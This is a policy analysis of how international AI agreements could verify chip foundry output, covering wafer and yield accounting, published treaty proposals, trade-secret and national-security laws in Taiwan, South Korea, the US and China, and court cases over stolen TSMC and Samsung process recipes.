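# Commercial secrecy and the verification of chip foundries

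## What a chip foundry does and what an inspector would have to count

A semiconductor foundry is a company that makes computer chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest, and its competitors include Samsung in South Korea and SMIC in China. Each chip factory is called a fab, and a foundry may run many. Foundries make nearly all the processors used to train and run large AI systems. Several research groups have therefore proposed international agreements under which states would limit or track AI chip production. A verifier acting for the parties would check that each fab made no more than it reported.

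No such inspection regime exists. Foundries would probably object to one. They keep secret how they make chips, what share of the chips work and who ordered them, and an inspector walking through a fab might learn something about each. Chemical, nuclear and biological arms control have all met similar objections, and the chip industry has had its own disputes over disclosure, but these cases are only analogies for foundry inspection. How much an inspector would need to see depends first on how a fab works.

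### One wafer's path

The raw material is a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across, on which a fab makes many chips at once. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), written for ASML, the Dutch company that builds lithography machines, describes the process. First a machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The wafer then enters a lithography machine, which shines ultraviolet light through a reticle (a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip) and shrinks the pattern onto the resist. Light makes the usual kind of resist soluble, so a developer washes the exposed areas away, and gases or chemical baths then etch the film underneath. For some layers the fab also fires ions into the silicon to control how it conducts, which creates the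 transistors.

The cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Li puts the whole sequence at thousands of steps, which can take more than three months. The exact settings and order of those steps make up the process recipe. Even a reticle may reveal part of the recipe, because engineers often distort its pattern so that it prints correctly, and they base the distortion on machine data and test wafers.

A finished wafer carries a grid of dies, each one a chip. It may hold thousands of small dies or a few dozen large ones, and AI processors are among the largest. Electrical probes test the dies while they are still on the wafer, and the share that work is the yield. The wafer then often leaves the fab whole. A packaging plant cuts it up, mounts each good die on a base with electrical connections, encloses it and, as TechTarget describes, runs a final test before sale. For an AI processor, the plant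 also places stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the main die, and that memory comes from other fabs.

No single company sees all of this. The designer, such as Nvidia, holds the circuit design and sends the foundry a layout. The foundry holds the recipe, the yield, the number of wafers entering production (its wafer starts) and the list of who ordered what. Toolmakers know which machines they sold to which fab, and they learn something about how the machines run from servicing them. The packager knows how many dies arrived, how many passed the final test and how much memory was packaged with them. This division is largely inferred from who does which job, and the roles overlap in practice. TSMC, for example, also dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI processors need, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

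A verifier looking for AI chips would find them among a great many other products. TSMC's *Company Profile* reports that in 2025 the company used 305 distinct technologies to make 12,682 products for 534 customers, in plants that can together produce more than 17 million 300-millimetre wafers or their equivalent a year. AI processors can account for only a small fraction of those products.

### The claim and its arithmetic

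The statement to verify is narrow: a declared fab made no controlled AI chips beyond its declared output. "Controlled" covers whatever types the agreement lists, and declared output is the number and type of such chips that the fab reports having made. Secret fabs fall outside the claim, and so do chips that leave a fab lawfully and vanish later. Both matter to a treaty, but they call for other methods. Inside the declared fab the question is one of bookkeeping:

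good dies = finished wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers of a large AI processor. A die of 800 square millimetres fits about 60 times on a 300-millimetre wafer, allowing for waste at the curved edge. If 60 percent of the dies work, the fab has 360,000 to declare. If 70 percent work, it has 420,000, but it can declare 360,000 by claiming that only 60 percent work, send the other 60,000 elsewhere and still show the inspector accurate wafer records. An inspector who knows the number of wafers and the size of the die, but not the yield, can conclude only that the fab made at most 600,000 working dies.

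A verifier who counts good dies directly, after the wafer test or at packaging, doesn't need the yield figure. This works only if every die goes through the counting point, including those the fab has written off. A working die that the fab records as dead is an undeclared chip, so the verifier has to track the scrap as well as the product.

A fab's output in one quarter comes largely from wafers it started the quarter before, and a busy fab always has a large stock of half-made wafers between machines. An auditor would have to count these as inventory. The wafers on hand at the start of a period, plus those started, minus those finished or scrapped, should equal the wafers on hand at the end. The auditor would also have to distinguish dies from finished products, because some products, such as Nvidia's Blackwell processors, join two large dies in one package.

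### What recent proposals ask of fabs

Fabs attract treaty designers because few of these facilities can make cutting-edge AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number below 20. It proposes physical inspection and continuous monitoring to check that a fab has the capacity it claims, makes or distributes no chips without authorization, and builds in any on-chip controls the agreement requires. The methods include inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. Production facilities would also register with a central verifier, and firms would document each transfer of components along the supply chain.

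The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, followed with a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have a technical body monitor chip production from fabrication through memory, testing, packaging and assembly, and track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. Where tracking is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop. The governing council, at first the United States and China, could also cap annual output so that no country builds up enough capacity to race ahead after leaving the agreement.

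*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that fab inspections might check, for example, that a fab stays under a maximum number of chips or makes only authorized designs. Checking a cap requires a count of chips by type, but checking designs requires someone to compare what is on the wafer with an approved original, which exposes much more of the customer's intellectual property to the verifier.

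Even to count AI chips, an inspector has to recognise them, and the draft treaty leaves both the precise definition and the monitoring methods to annexes that negotiators would have to write. According to its notes, a chip's function is hard to discern from the outside, but today's AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips made with some of the same processes because they have large high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Neither feature helps an inspector much inside a fab, because the memory is added only at packaging and the matrix circuits are part of the customer's design. Die size is a cruder clue. A wafer with 60 large dies looks different from one with several hundred phone chips, but some server and network processors are large too. For more certainty, an inspector would need to see some of the design, have a trustworthy record of which reticles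 printed which wafers, or be able to follow the wafers to the packager. These points about inspecting a fab are inferred from the order of the manufacturing steps and don't come from the draft.

Counting at the packaging stage has another advantage. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and a given model of AI processor takes a fixed number of stacks. An inspector could therefore use memory deliveries as an independent check on the number of processors, at least until a designer finds a way to do without high-bandwidth memory.

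It is unsettled how exact the count must be. The draft treaty calls for tracking all new AI chips and requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia processor that serves as its unit. In the invented example above, a single wafer would supply 36 good dies, which is more than twice the threshold if each die matches an H100. Losing one wafer would matter little, because Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the scale of training that the treaty prohibits, so 36 would need a little under one. But an error of one percent in the same example comes to 3,600 chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sets a looser standard, detecting very large numbers of hidden chips, which an audit with errors of about one percent might meet.

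Baker's paper predates the other proposals and took its methods from nuclear arms control. For a fab that reports its machines honestly but under-reports what they make, it lists:

- instruments on the chip-making machines, or on their power systems, to monitor production levels;
- monitoring of the fab's purchases, to find undeclared supplies of manufacturing materials;
- continuous monitoring of the perimeter and exits, a method familiar from missile plants under a 1987 US–Soviet treaty, to find undeclared shipments.

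Baker also lists searching a declared fab and comparing the building with its declared layout as ways to guard against machines hidden inside. Baker meant the list to show that workable methods exist and expressly did not recommend it as policy.

These measures differ in how close they come to a foundry's secrets, though Baker does not rank them that way. Inspectors at an exit see boxes of wafers. Purchase records set an upper limit on estimates of wafer starts, but they also show which chemicals a fab buys and in what proportions, and a competitor might infer something about the recipe from that. An instrument on an etching machine comes closest. Baker does say that inspecting the machines themselves, to confirm that they build required features into chips, could be harder and more disruptive than examining finished chips and could raise stronger concerns about information security.

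Inspectors could intrude less by relying on cruder evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines could set an upper bound on its output, and that the presence of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes, would show what class of chip it can produce. Such a bound is hard to fake but probably too loose to verify a fab's claimed output of AI chips. It would include phone chips if the fab makes them on the same machines, and an honest fab could produce far less than the bound. The paper would also let inspectors sample chips midway through production, which would again require access to the factory floor. It accepts that trade secrets may justify limits on access, but its example is an AI training run.

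Published proposals call for production data more often than for entry to fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found fab inspections in three of them, tracking of chip production in six and production caps in two. They judge the general approach technically sufficient, partly because the parties could halt production if all else failed. But their analysis covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which are most of the difficulty for foundries. Halting production because a fab will not show inspectors enough would hurt its customers and host country as well as its owner.

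Estimates of readiness also call for caution. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including of fabs, as deployable now, limited mainly by the labour it requires. But the high technological readiness it cites as support is for data centres, where an inspector counts finished chips in racks. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more guarded about verification in general. They describe mechanisms of varying maturity and expect practical arrangements to require further research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry.

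### What the count depends on

The table uses the accounting identity to make a preliminary sorting of the information in and around a fab by how much inspectors need it. This sorting is an inference, and it assumes that inspectors can count good dies directly at some point between the wafer test and packaging. If they cannot, the number of finished wafers, the number of dies per wafer and the yield become necessary rather than just helpful.

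| Information | Who holds it | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of good controlled dies, by type | Foundry, packager | Must know |
| Which products on the line are controlled types | Designer, foundry | Must know |
| Fate of scrapped wafers and rejected dies | Foundry, packager | Must know |
| Wafer starts and finished wafers | Foundry | Would help |
| Dies per wafer | Designer, foundry | Would help |
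| Yield | Foundry | Would help |
| Purchases of blank wafers and high-bandwidth memory | Foundry, packager, suppliers | Would help |
| Number and type of lithography machines | Foundry, toolmaker | Would help |
| Process recipe | Foundry, toolmakers in part | Would see only by accident |
| Customers and orders for uncontrolled chips | Foundry | Would see only by accident |
| Detailed circuit layouts | Designer, foundry | Would see only by accident, unless the rule concerns designs |

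## The secrecy objection and the laws behind it

An inspector who wants only a count of good dies may still walk past a screen that shows how a machine is set. Foundries have not yet had to argue the point over AI chips, so the argument below is a reconstruction. It has five premises, and its conclusion is that foundries should refuse inspection:

1. A verifier cannot confirm a fab's output without seeing the fab's secrets.
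2. Those secrets are worth a great deal to rivals.
3. What inspectors see will leak, or someone will use it against the firm.
4. Nobody can undo the loss or compensate the firm for it.
5. The foundry is often not free to consent, because the secret also belongs to its customers or its state.

If a verifier can confirm output without the secrets, most of the objection fails, however valuable the secrets are. If a verifier does need them, premises 2 to 4 give the foundry a reason to refuse, and premise 5 would prevent even a willing foundry from sharing them. Later sections test premises 1 to 3. Premises 4 and 5 depend on the law, which has several easily confused notions of a secret.

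### Four legal notions

Article 39 of the *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS)*, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, protects information that is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with it, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its lawful holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The firm that owns the secret can stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing it without consent by dishonest commercial means, such as breach of contract or breach of confidence. A foundry can therefore show its own recipe to an inspector who is bound to confidence without breaking trade-secret law, and the recipe remains a trade secret. Article 39 has a separate rule for data that companies must submit to governments, but it covers only test data for new medicines and farm chemicals.

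Confidential business information is a wider category, and it matters once an authority obtains the information. The closest model for fab inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans chemical weapons and opens commercial chemical plants to inspectors. BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, the rules that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies to those inspections, lists thirteen categories. They include pricing, personnel and research data, any commercial sale or shipment of a chemical, "any plant design, process, technology or operating method", and, last, trade secrets that fit none of the other categories. The list also covers any result that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a plant produces, which is much of what the inspectors come to check. By analogy, a fab's declared output would be confidential business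 information, but the verifier would still receive it.

State-protected technology is technology that a government has listed because losing it would hurt the country as well as the firm. Taiwan's National Security Act (*國家安全法*, 2022) sets two tests for what it calls national core key technology. First, the technology's transfer or leak abroad must threaten major damage to national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. Second, the technology must either need control because of an international convention, defence or critical infrastructure, or be capable of giving Taiwan a leading technology or a large competitive gain. The first list, from December 2023, had 22 items, including chip processes at 14 nanometres and smaller (TrendForce, *Taiwan Lists 22 Critical Technologies to Face Strict Controls*, 2023) and advanced chip packaging (Taipei Times, 2023).

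That list has grown quickly. The government added ten items at the end of 2024 and extended the list to 42 in February 2026, according to Liao, Jen and colleagues (2026) in *Corporate M and A 2026*. The Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 (2026) reported that a draft of 11 November 2026 would raise the total to 46 by the end of the year, with changes in semiconductors, AI and other fields. A treaty that named the processes protected today could therefore be out of date before inspections began.

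South Korea has a similar category called national core technology. It covered 75 technologies in 13 fields before a revision in July 2024, according to the legal publisher Asialaw. Amendments passed that December let the authorities order an official ruling on whether a firm holds such technology, and a firm that does must register, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*.

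Export controls depend on who receives the technology. A government forbids the transfer of listed technology to certain countries or people without a licence, even if the owner consents. Some export-controlled technology is also state-protected, but the two categories are not identical. In 2024 Kim Mi-yong, a former US export-control official, pointed out that the wording of Taiwan's core technology list differs from that of its Foreign Trade Act, which requires exporters to get permits. Taiwan's science council replied that the list is meant to stop foreign actors from stealing trade secrets, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. A permit under one law would therefore not necessarily satisfy the other.

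One recipe can fall into all four categories. A customer's order for phone chips would usually be a trade secret and confidential business information, but probably not state-protected or export-controlled.

### One screen in four fabs

Suppose an agreement has put inspectors into fabs, but no country has changed its laws to match. An inspector from a rival state walks past an etching machine and reads the gas flows, pressures and step times on its screen. The inspector is Chinese if the fab is in Taiwan, South Korea or Arizona, and American if it is in Shanghai. No court has decided such a case, so the answers below are inferred from the laws.

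In Taiwan, an inspector would probably break no law by reading the screen if the foundry had let them stand there. Article 3 of the National Security Act forbids anyone acting for a foreign power to obtain a core-technology secret by theft, deception, coercion, unauthorized copying or other improper means. It also forbids them to copy, use or leak the secret without authorization or beyond what was authorized. An inspector who photographed the screen against the rules, or passed the settings to a Chinese fab, would face five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about US$3 million). Someone who did these things without acting for a foreign power, but intending the secret to be used abroad, would face three to ten years.

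The foundry's authorization thus matters a good deal in Taiwanese law. Prosecutors must also prove that the information is both a trade secret and a listed technology, a double burden that the prosecutor Liu Yi-chun criticized in the Taipei Times (2023). In *營業秘密議題及相關國外法制研究* (2022), Liu traces the new offences to American and South Korean models and expects the burden of proof to be high. The law is nevertheless in use, and in *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection*, Chang links the reforms to several recent criminal cases over leaked chip secrets.

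Article 9 of Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act, in the translation published by the country's economics ministry (MOEA), bars government employees from disclosing without due cause the secrets they learn on duty. An international inspector is not a Taiwanese government employee, so a new statute would have to extend that duty to cover inspectors.

South Korean law puts the foundry at more risk. The stated purpose of the *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023 translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) is to strengthen Korean industry and contribute to national security. A company that exports national core technology needs the minister's approval if the state helped pay for the research, and must otherwise report the export in advance. If showing the screen counts as a transfer, Samsung could break that rule by showing it, even though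 it owns the recipe.

Inspectors also face more legal risk than they used to. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that Article 14 used to ban leaks by people with a duty of confidence only if they meant to profit unjustly or harm the owner. An inspector who talked carelessly could have argued that they had no such aim. Amendments in force since July 2025 extended the offences to intentional leaks without that aim and raised the top fine for leaking core technology from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won, Financial News (2025) reported. South Korea then extended its espionage offence to cover foreign entities generally, effective 13 September 2026. The law firm Yoon & Yang, in *Espionage Law Amendment in 70 Years* (2026), treats the boundaries of "state secrets" as a main uncertainty for businesses, and it is unclear whether a process setting would count as one.

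At its fab in Arizona, TSMC itself could break the law by showing equipment to a foreign inspector. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Letting someone look at equipment counts as a release if it reveals the technology, so TSMC would need a licence before the inspection.

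Whether the inspector needs a licence depends on their nationality and on how the Commerce Department classifies the technology, and some of the chip controls introduced since 2022 do not apply to deemed exports. A licence exception for governments and international bodies already covers inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A new foundry inspectorate would need a similar provision. If the Chinese inspector took the settings to benefit a foreign government, the US Economic Espionage Act would apply as well.

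Shanghai is the hardest case to predict. China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological matters that affect national security and interests, but only if officials have classified them. SMIC's most advanced processes are plausible candidates for classification. The counter-espionage law, as amended in 2023, also covers unclassified documents and data that bear on national security and interests. China's criminal law punishes anyone who steals trade secrets for a foreign organization or illegally supplies them to one. The Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, but a treaty inspectorate may be neither. A manager at SMIC could not settle these questions alone, and would be prudent to show inspectors nothing until the state gave written permission.

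### Undoing and paying for a leak

Premise 4 is correct that nobody can make a rival forget a recipe. A recipe loses its legal protection once people in the industry generally know it, because it no longer meets the secrecy condition in TRIPS. But a recipe that one inspector has learned is still far from generally known, so the foundry keeps its rights. A court can forbid a rival to use what it has learned if the court has power over that rival, but a Taiwanese court has little power over a fab in Shanghai.

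Compensation is at least legally possible, and chemical inspections provide a precedent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality. But Title 22 of the U.S. Code provides for cases in which a court holds the US government liable to an American company for losses after an OPCW employee discloses the company's confidential business information. The company can then recover from a government that is able to pay, without suing an international body or a foreign competitor.

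A foundry would still have to prove the cause and size of its loss. A rival whose process improves may have learned from former employees, a toolmaker or its own experiments. Suppose a leak costs a foundry with annual sales of $100 billion two percent of those sales for two years. At a gross margin of 50 percent, the loss is $2 billion. South Korea's maximum fine is 6.5 billion won, or about $5 million, and it goes to the treasury. Taiwanese courts can exceed the statutory maximum fine when the offender gained more than that amount, up to ten times the gain, but this would not compensate the foundry either. A credible promise to a foundry would need money set aside in advance and a standard of proof the foundry could realistically meet. These are inferences, since the chemical precedent has never had to cover a loss that large.

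Damages also compensate only the firm. Taiwan and South Korea list certain technologies as protected because they see a national interest in keeping them, and no damages award would restore a country's lead in chipmaking. Premise 4 therefore overstates the problem for ordinary trade secrets but is largely correct for state-protected technology. The state would have to weigh the loss of that technology before it signed.

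### Who can give consent

Premise 5 is mostly true of current law. It is weakest in Taiwan, where the security offences depend heavily on whether the owner authorized the act, and strongest where a foundry needs a licence or official approval before it shows anything. But legislatures made these restrictions and can make exceptions to them, as they do in implementing legislation, the domestic law that gives effect to a treaty.

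The United States passed such a law for chemical plants in October 1998, about eighteen months after the convention took effect. The law requires a designated national authority to authorize each inspection. For many plants, the government also negotiates an agreement with the OPCW that lists which areas, equipment, computers and records are open to inspectors and which are closed. The owner may help prepare for those negotiations. During the visit, the plant tells a team of US officials what is confidential, and they can have anything irrelevant to the inspection covered or removed. For the rest, the BIS rules provide that the government will disclose confidential business information to the OPCW's staff or to other member states, in line with the convention's confidentiality provisions. This can include operating methods and production quantities.

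A similar statute for fabs could make it lawful to disclose a recipe setting that came into view during an inspection, and could exempt the inspectors from the deemed-export rule. Customers' secrets are harder to deal with. Foundry contracts commonly permit disclosures that the law compels, but a foundry that admits inspectors voluntarily may not be under compulsion. Under the US chemical law, an owner can refuse consent, and the government can then ask a judge for a warrant. A foundry with nervous customers might prefer the warrant, because it would show that the foundry had no choice. This is an inference about how such contracts would work. A drafter could avoid the problem by making disclosure to inspectors mandatory.

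The chemical law also lets the president object to an individual inspector whose participation would threaten national security or "economic well-being", and no court can review the objection. A foundry worried about a rival's engineers would want the same power. But if both sides of an AI agreement used it freely, neither would have inspectors it trusted in the other's fabs, so the agreement would probably have to limit it.

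Foundries have better reason to worry about what their own government does with the information. The BIS rules require disclosure to other federal agencies for the enforcement of any law, and to congressional committees on written request. They also allow public release if officials find it serves the national interest. Records that a foundry hands over for a chip count could therefore end up in an export-control case against it or one of its customers. Congress barred employees of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies from accompanying chemical inspectors, but that restriction applies to the visit, not the data. A statute for fabs could forbid any use of the data beyond verification, but officials would then have to ignore evidence of other offences.

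One statute is not enough, because US export rules apply to American technology even when it is abroad. An engineer in Taiwan who shows a Chinese inspector the settings of an American machine may need permission from the US government as well as from the foundry. The United States would therefore have to authorize disclosure in Taiwanese and South Korean fabs too, and other countries with toolmakers might have to do the same.

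Taiwan presents a further difficulty, because most states do not recognize it and it is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could pass its own inspection law without joining a treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long inspected its nuclear facilities under arrangements that include a three-way agreement with the United States. A comparable agreement could cover TSMC's fabs, but China would have to accept an inspection arrangement with a government it does not recognize.

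## Process recipes

The machines that carry out a foundry's process recipe fill the cleanroom, so an inspector on the factory floor can hardly avoid being near them. How much the inspector could learn there depends on what the recipe contains.

Engineers often use "recipe" to mean the file of settings that one machine loads for one step, and call the ordered list of steps the "process flow". A process recipe in the full sense consists of both.

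A chip design specifies where the transistors and wires go, while a process recipe specifies how the fab makes them. A fab can use one recipe to make hundreds of designs. To help customers design chips it can manufacture, a foundry gives them a process design kit, a confidential package of layout rules and electrical models. Customers learn from the kit how close together two wires can be, but not which gases the fab uses to etch the gap between them. Foundries therefore already show outsiders what a process can do without revealing how it works.

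A patent's owner publicly discloses an invention in return for an exclusive right, usually for 20 years. The patent tends to claim broad ranges of conditions, not the settings that one fab has found to work best.

Tacit know-how is what engineers have learned but nobody has written down, such as which small drift in a reading will ruin a batch. Without it, a thief can make only limited use of a stolen recipe. Intel found it so hard to move processes between its own fabs that it adopted a policy called Copy Exactly!, under which a new fab reproduces the original's equipment and conditions in minute detail.

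### One step among hundreds

Some steps etch narrow lines into silicon with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. The recipe for such a step might hold the chamber at 10 millitorr, about a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, and feed in hydrogen bromide, chlorine and oxygen at 150, 50 and 5 cubic centimetres a minute. It might keep the wafer at 60°C, use 600 watts to sustain the plasma and 100 watts to pull ions onto the wafer, and run for 45 seconds. These numbers are invented, but real etching steps specify the same kinds of settings, often in several stages with different values. Small changes matter. For example, a little oxygen protects the walls of the trench, but too much can stop the etch.

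Most layers also need cleaning and measurement between the main steps, and the finest may need several rounds of exposure and etching because a single exposure cannot print their lines close enough together. A South Korean court counted 620 steps in one Samsung memory recipe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. Li's figure of thousands is for chipmaking in general, and any such total depends on what counts as a step.

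The steps also constrain each other. If a film comes out slightly too thick, the next etch has to run longer. Heat from a late step spreads the ions that an earlier step fired into the silicon, so engineers must account for all the later heating when they choose the ion dose. A single step with six settings and three candidate values for each has 729 possible combinations, and two such steps that affect each other have more than half a million. Engineers test only a small fraction of these, but each test uses wafers and machine time, and the electrical results may take weeks. A rival with the finished recipe could skip much of that search, although it would still have to adjust the settings to its own machines.

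### What a visitor could learn

In a modern fab, wafers travel between machines in sealed boxes, mostly on overhead rails, and the machines process them in closed chambers. A visitor on a short walk through the cleanroom could estimate the size of the fab and read the toolmakers' names on the machines.

A trained engineer with time to list the machines would learn more. A high ratio of etching and deposition machines to lithography machines would suggest that the fab prints some layers more than once, and the label on a gas cabinet might reveal a new material. But toolmakers already know part of this, and specialist laboratories buy chips, cut them open and photograph the layers under electron microscopes, so a rival can learn the dimensions and materials of a chip on sale without entering the fab. The rival cannot easily work out the process settings from the chip, or learn anything this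 way about a process whose chips are not yet on sale.

A machine's screen can show settings directly, usually one step at a time. An inspector who read ten steps a day would need 62 days to read a 620-step recipe, and would also have to work out which product and layer each step belonged to. The risk is greater than those 62 days suggest, because a rival may already have solved 600 of the steps and be stuck on only a few. A copied file, by contrast, can hold the whole sequence, the permitted range for each setting and the results of failed experiments.

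The table ranks these kinds of access by the most harm each could plausibly do. The ranking is inferred from how fabs work, since nobody has published measurements.

| Access | What it reveals | Value to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Copied file of the recipe | Steps, order, settings, possibly test results | Very high |
| Screens or documents the viewer has chosen | Settings and results for the steps of interest | High |
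| Passing glimpse of a machine's screen | Some settings for one step | Usually low, but high for a critical step |
| Survey of machines, gases and layout | Capacity, suppliers, hints about materials and patterning | Moderate |
| Short walk through the cleanroom | Size of the fab, some toolmakers | Low |

### The thefts

Courts have dealt with several thefts from the top two rows. The most thoroughly reported case involves TSMC's 2-nanometre process. According to 張 (2026), in *台積電內鬼工程師最終判決出爐！主謀陳力銘10年定讞*, Chen Li-ming was an engineer in the yield department of TSMC's Fab 12 before he joined the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker. From August 2023 he repeatedly asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops and photographed the screens with his phone. Another TSMC engineer, who had no access to the database, used an unsuspecting colleague's login between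 May 2024 and June 2025 to photograph confidential material, which he sent to Chen. These details come from 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), which adds that the material included experimental results.

謝 (2026) reported in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* that, according to prosecutors, Chen wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that they would qualify for TSMC's 2-nanometre production line. The intended beneficiary was therefore a supplier that hoped to sell TSMC more machines. Investigators later found other TSMC secrets on a Tokyo Electron hard drive, covering processes at 14 nanometres and below and the gases, chemicals and equipment they use.

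In April 2026 Taiwan's intellectual property court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and the engineer with the borrowed login to six. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected both men's appeals on 30 July, which made the sentences final. Two other engineers, who did not appeal, received three years and two years. The court gave Tokyo Electron a suspended penalty on condition that it pay NT$100 million (about US$3 million) to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. An employee who had deleted Chen's photographs received a suspended sentence, and her appeal was still pending in July. The case was the first to reach judgment under the core-technology provisions of the National Security Act.

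In a second TSMC case, prosecutors charged a former deputy manager on 20 July 2026 with copying 21 documents without authorization and taking them home to study. They allege that in 2023 and early 2024 he and a Hong Kong man planned a semiconductor materials company in China, and that he wanted to impress its Chinese backers with his technical knowledge. TSMC noticed the copying and recovered all the documents. Prosecutors are asking for seven years in prison, and no verdict has been reported yet.

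Prosecutors almost certainly charged only one person, the deputy manager, though reports differ on the number. They dropped the case against the Hong Kong man because he had died. The prosecutors' statement, as relayed by 謝 (2026) in *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 起訴求刑7年*, lists only the deputy manager, as does Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, reports that four former employees were charged. That figure may come from the four people investigators questioned or checked, or from the four engineers convicted in the 2-nanometre case.

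The largest alleged loss was in memory chips. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won, more than US$1 billion, on an 18-nanometre process for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The process leaked in 2016 to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that then succeeded in mass production, according to 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”*. Korean prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that a departing Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of steps into a notebook by hand. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports that a former Samsung engineer surnamed Jeon, with almost three decades at the company, testified that the leaked technology let CXMT skip years of research. In September 2026 a convicted former department manager admitted on appeal that CXMT's process was Samsung's, according to 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사,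 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*.

In the Samsung cases, 유's article reports a sentence of six years and four months, and CNews' *Дерзкий китайский новичок, покоривший мировой рынок DRAM, использовал украденные у Samsung технологии* (2026) reports one of seven years. These probably belong to different defendants. 유 also puts the damage to the South Korean economy at tens of trillions of won. That figure is uncertain because CXMT also had experienced staff and Chinese state backing, and nobody can observe how it would have done without the recipe.

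In an earlier dispute, TSMC sued SMIC in California in December 2003 for patent infringement and theft of trade secrets. It alleged that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets with them. SMIC agreed in January 2005 to pay $175 million over six years. TSMC sued again in 2006, saying that SMIC had broken the settlement and was still using its secrets. After a jury found against SMIC in November 2009, SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC about 8 percent of its shares, with an option to buy more. Since the first settlement also covered patents, the payments are not a measure of what the recipes alone were worth.

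Smaller cases follow the same pattern. A former SK hynix employee in China printed or photographed documents from the company's internal server (Evertiq, *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm*, 2026). The case involved image-sensor technology, and the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence (Wang, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, 2026). In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged a former engineer at the memory maker Nanya with secretly filming confidential information to get a job in China (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data*).

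### Insiders and inspectors

These cases support premise 2 of the foundries' objection, that their secrets are worth a great deal to rivals. People risked long prison terms for recipes, and SMIC gave up hundreds of millions of dollars and part of its equity. The 2-nanometre case also shows that a fragment of a recipe can be worth stealing, since Chen wanted data that would help with etching and a toolmaker didn't need the rest.

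The cases give much less support to premise 3, that what inspectors see will leak. The known thieves were employees, former employees and a supplier's engineer with friends inside. They could choose which documents to take and often had months to do it, while an escorted inspector who passes a machine has neither that choice nor that much time. Even the supplier's engineer got his material by persuading people with database access to open the files for him, not by looking around during service visits.

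However, no treaty inspector has had routine access to an advanced fab, so the absence of inspectors from the court records proves little. The records also cover only detected thefts. TSMC told Nikkei Asia that it had found the 2-nanometre activity through routine monitoring, and prosecutors said the company reported unusual access patterns, according to The Decoder's *US considers tracking AI chips, TSMC fires employees*. Such monitoring can record who opened a file, but not what an inspector remembers from a screen. The notebook in the Samsung case shows that banning phones and cameras would not be enough.

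Repeated inspections could also do harm by giving a foreign intelligence service a lawful reason to send a trained person who could get to know engineers with access to files. But such services already have easier ways to meet engineers. In the case of the 21 documents, prosecutors say the Hong Kong man travelled to Taiwan as a businessman and tourist on instructions from a Chinese military office, and reached the deputy manager through a mutual acquaintance. Inspections would probably add only a little to the risk foundries already face if inspectors have little unsupervised contact with staff. This judgment is based on incentives and can't be confirmed from the theft cases.

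### Counting without the recipe

A verifier can confirm a fab's output without seeing its process recipe, so Premise 1, that confirming output requires seeing the fab's secrets, is wrong for recipes. The verifier can count good dies directly or calculate their number from the wafer count and yield, and neither method requires knowing a gas flow or an etching time.

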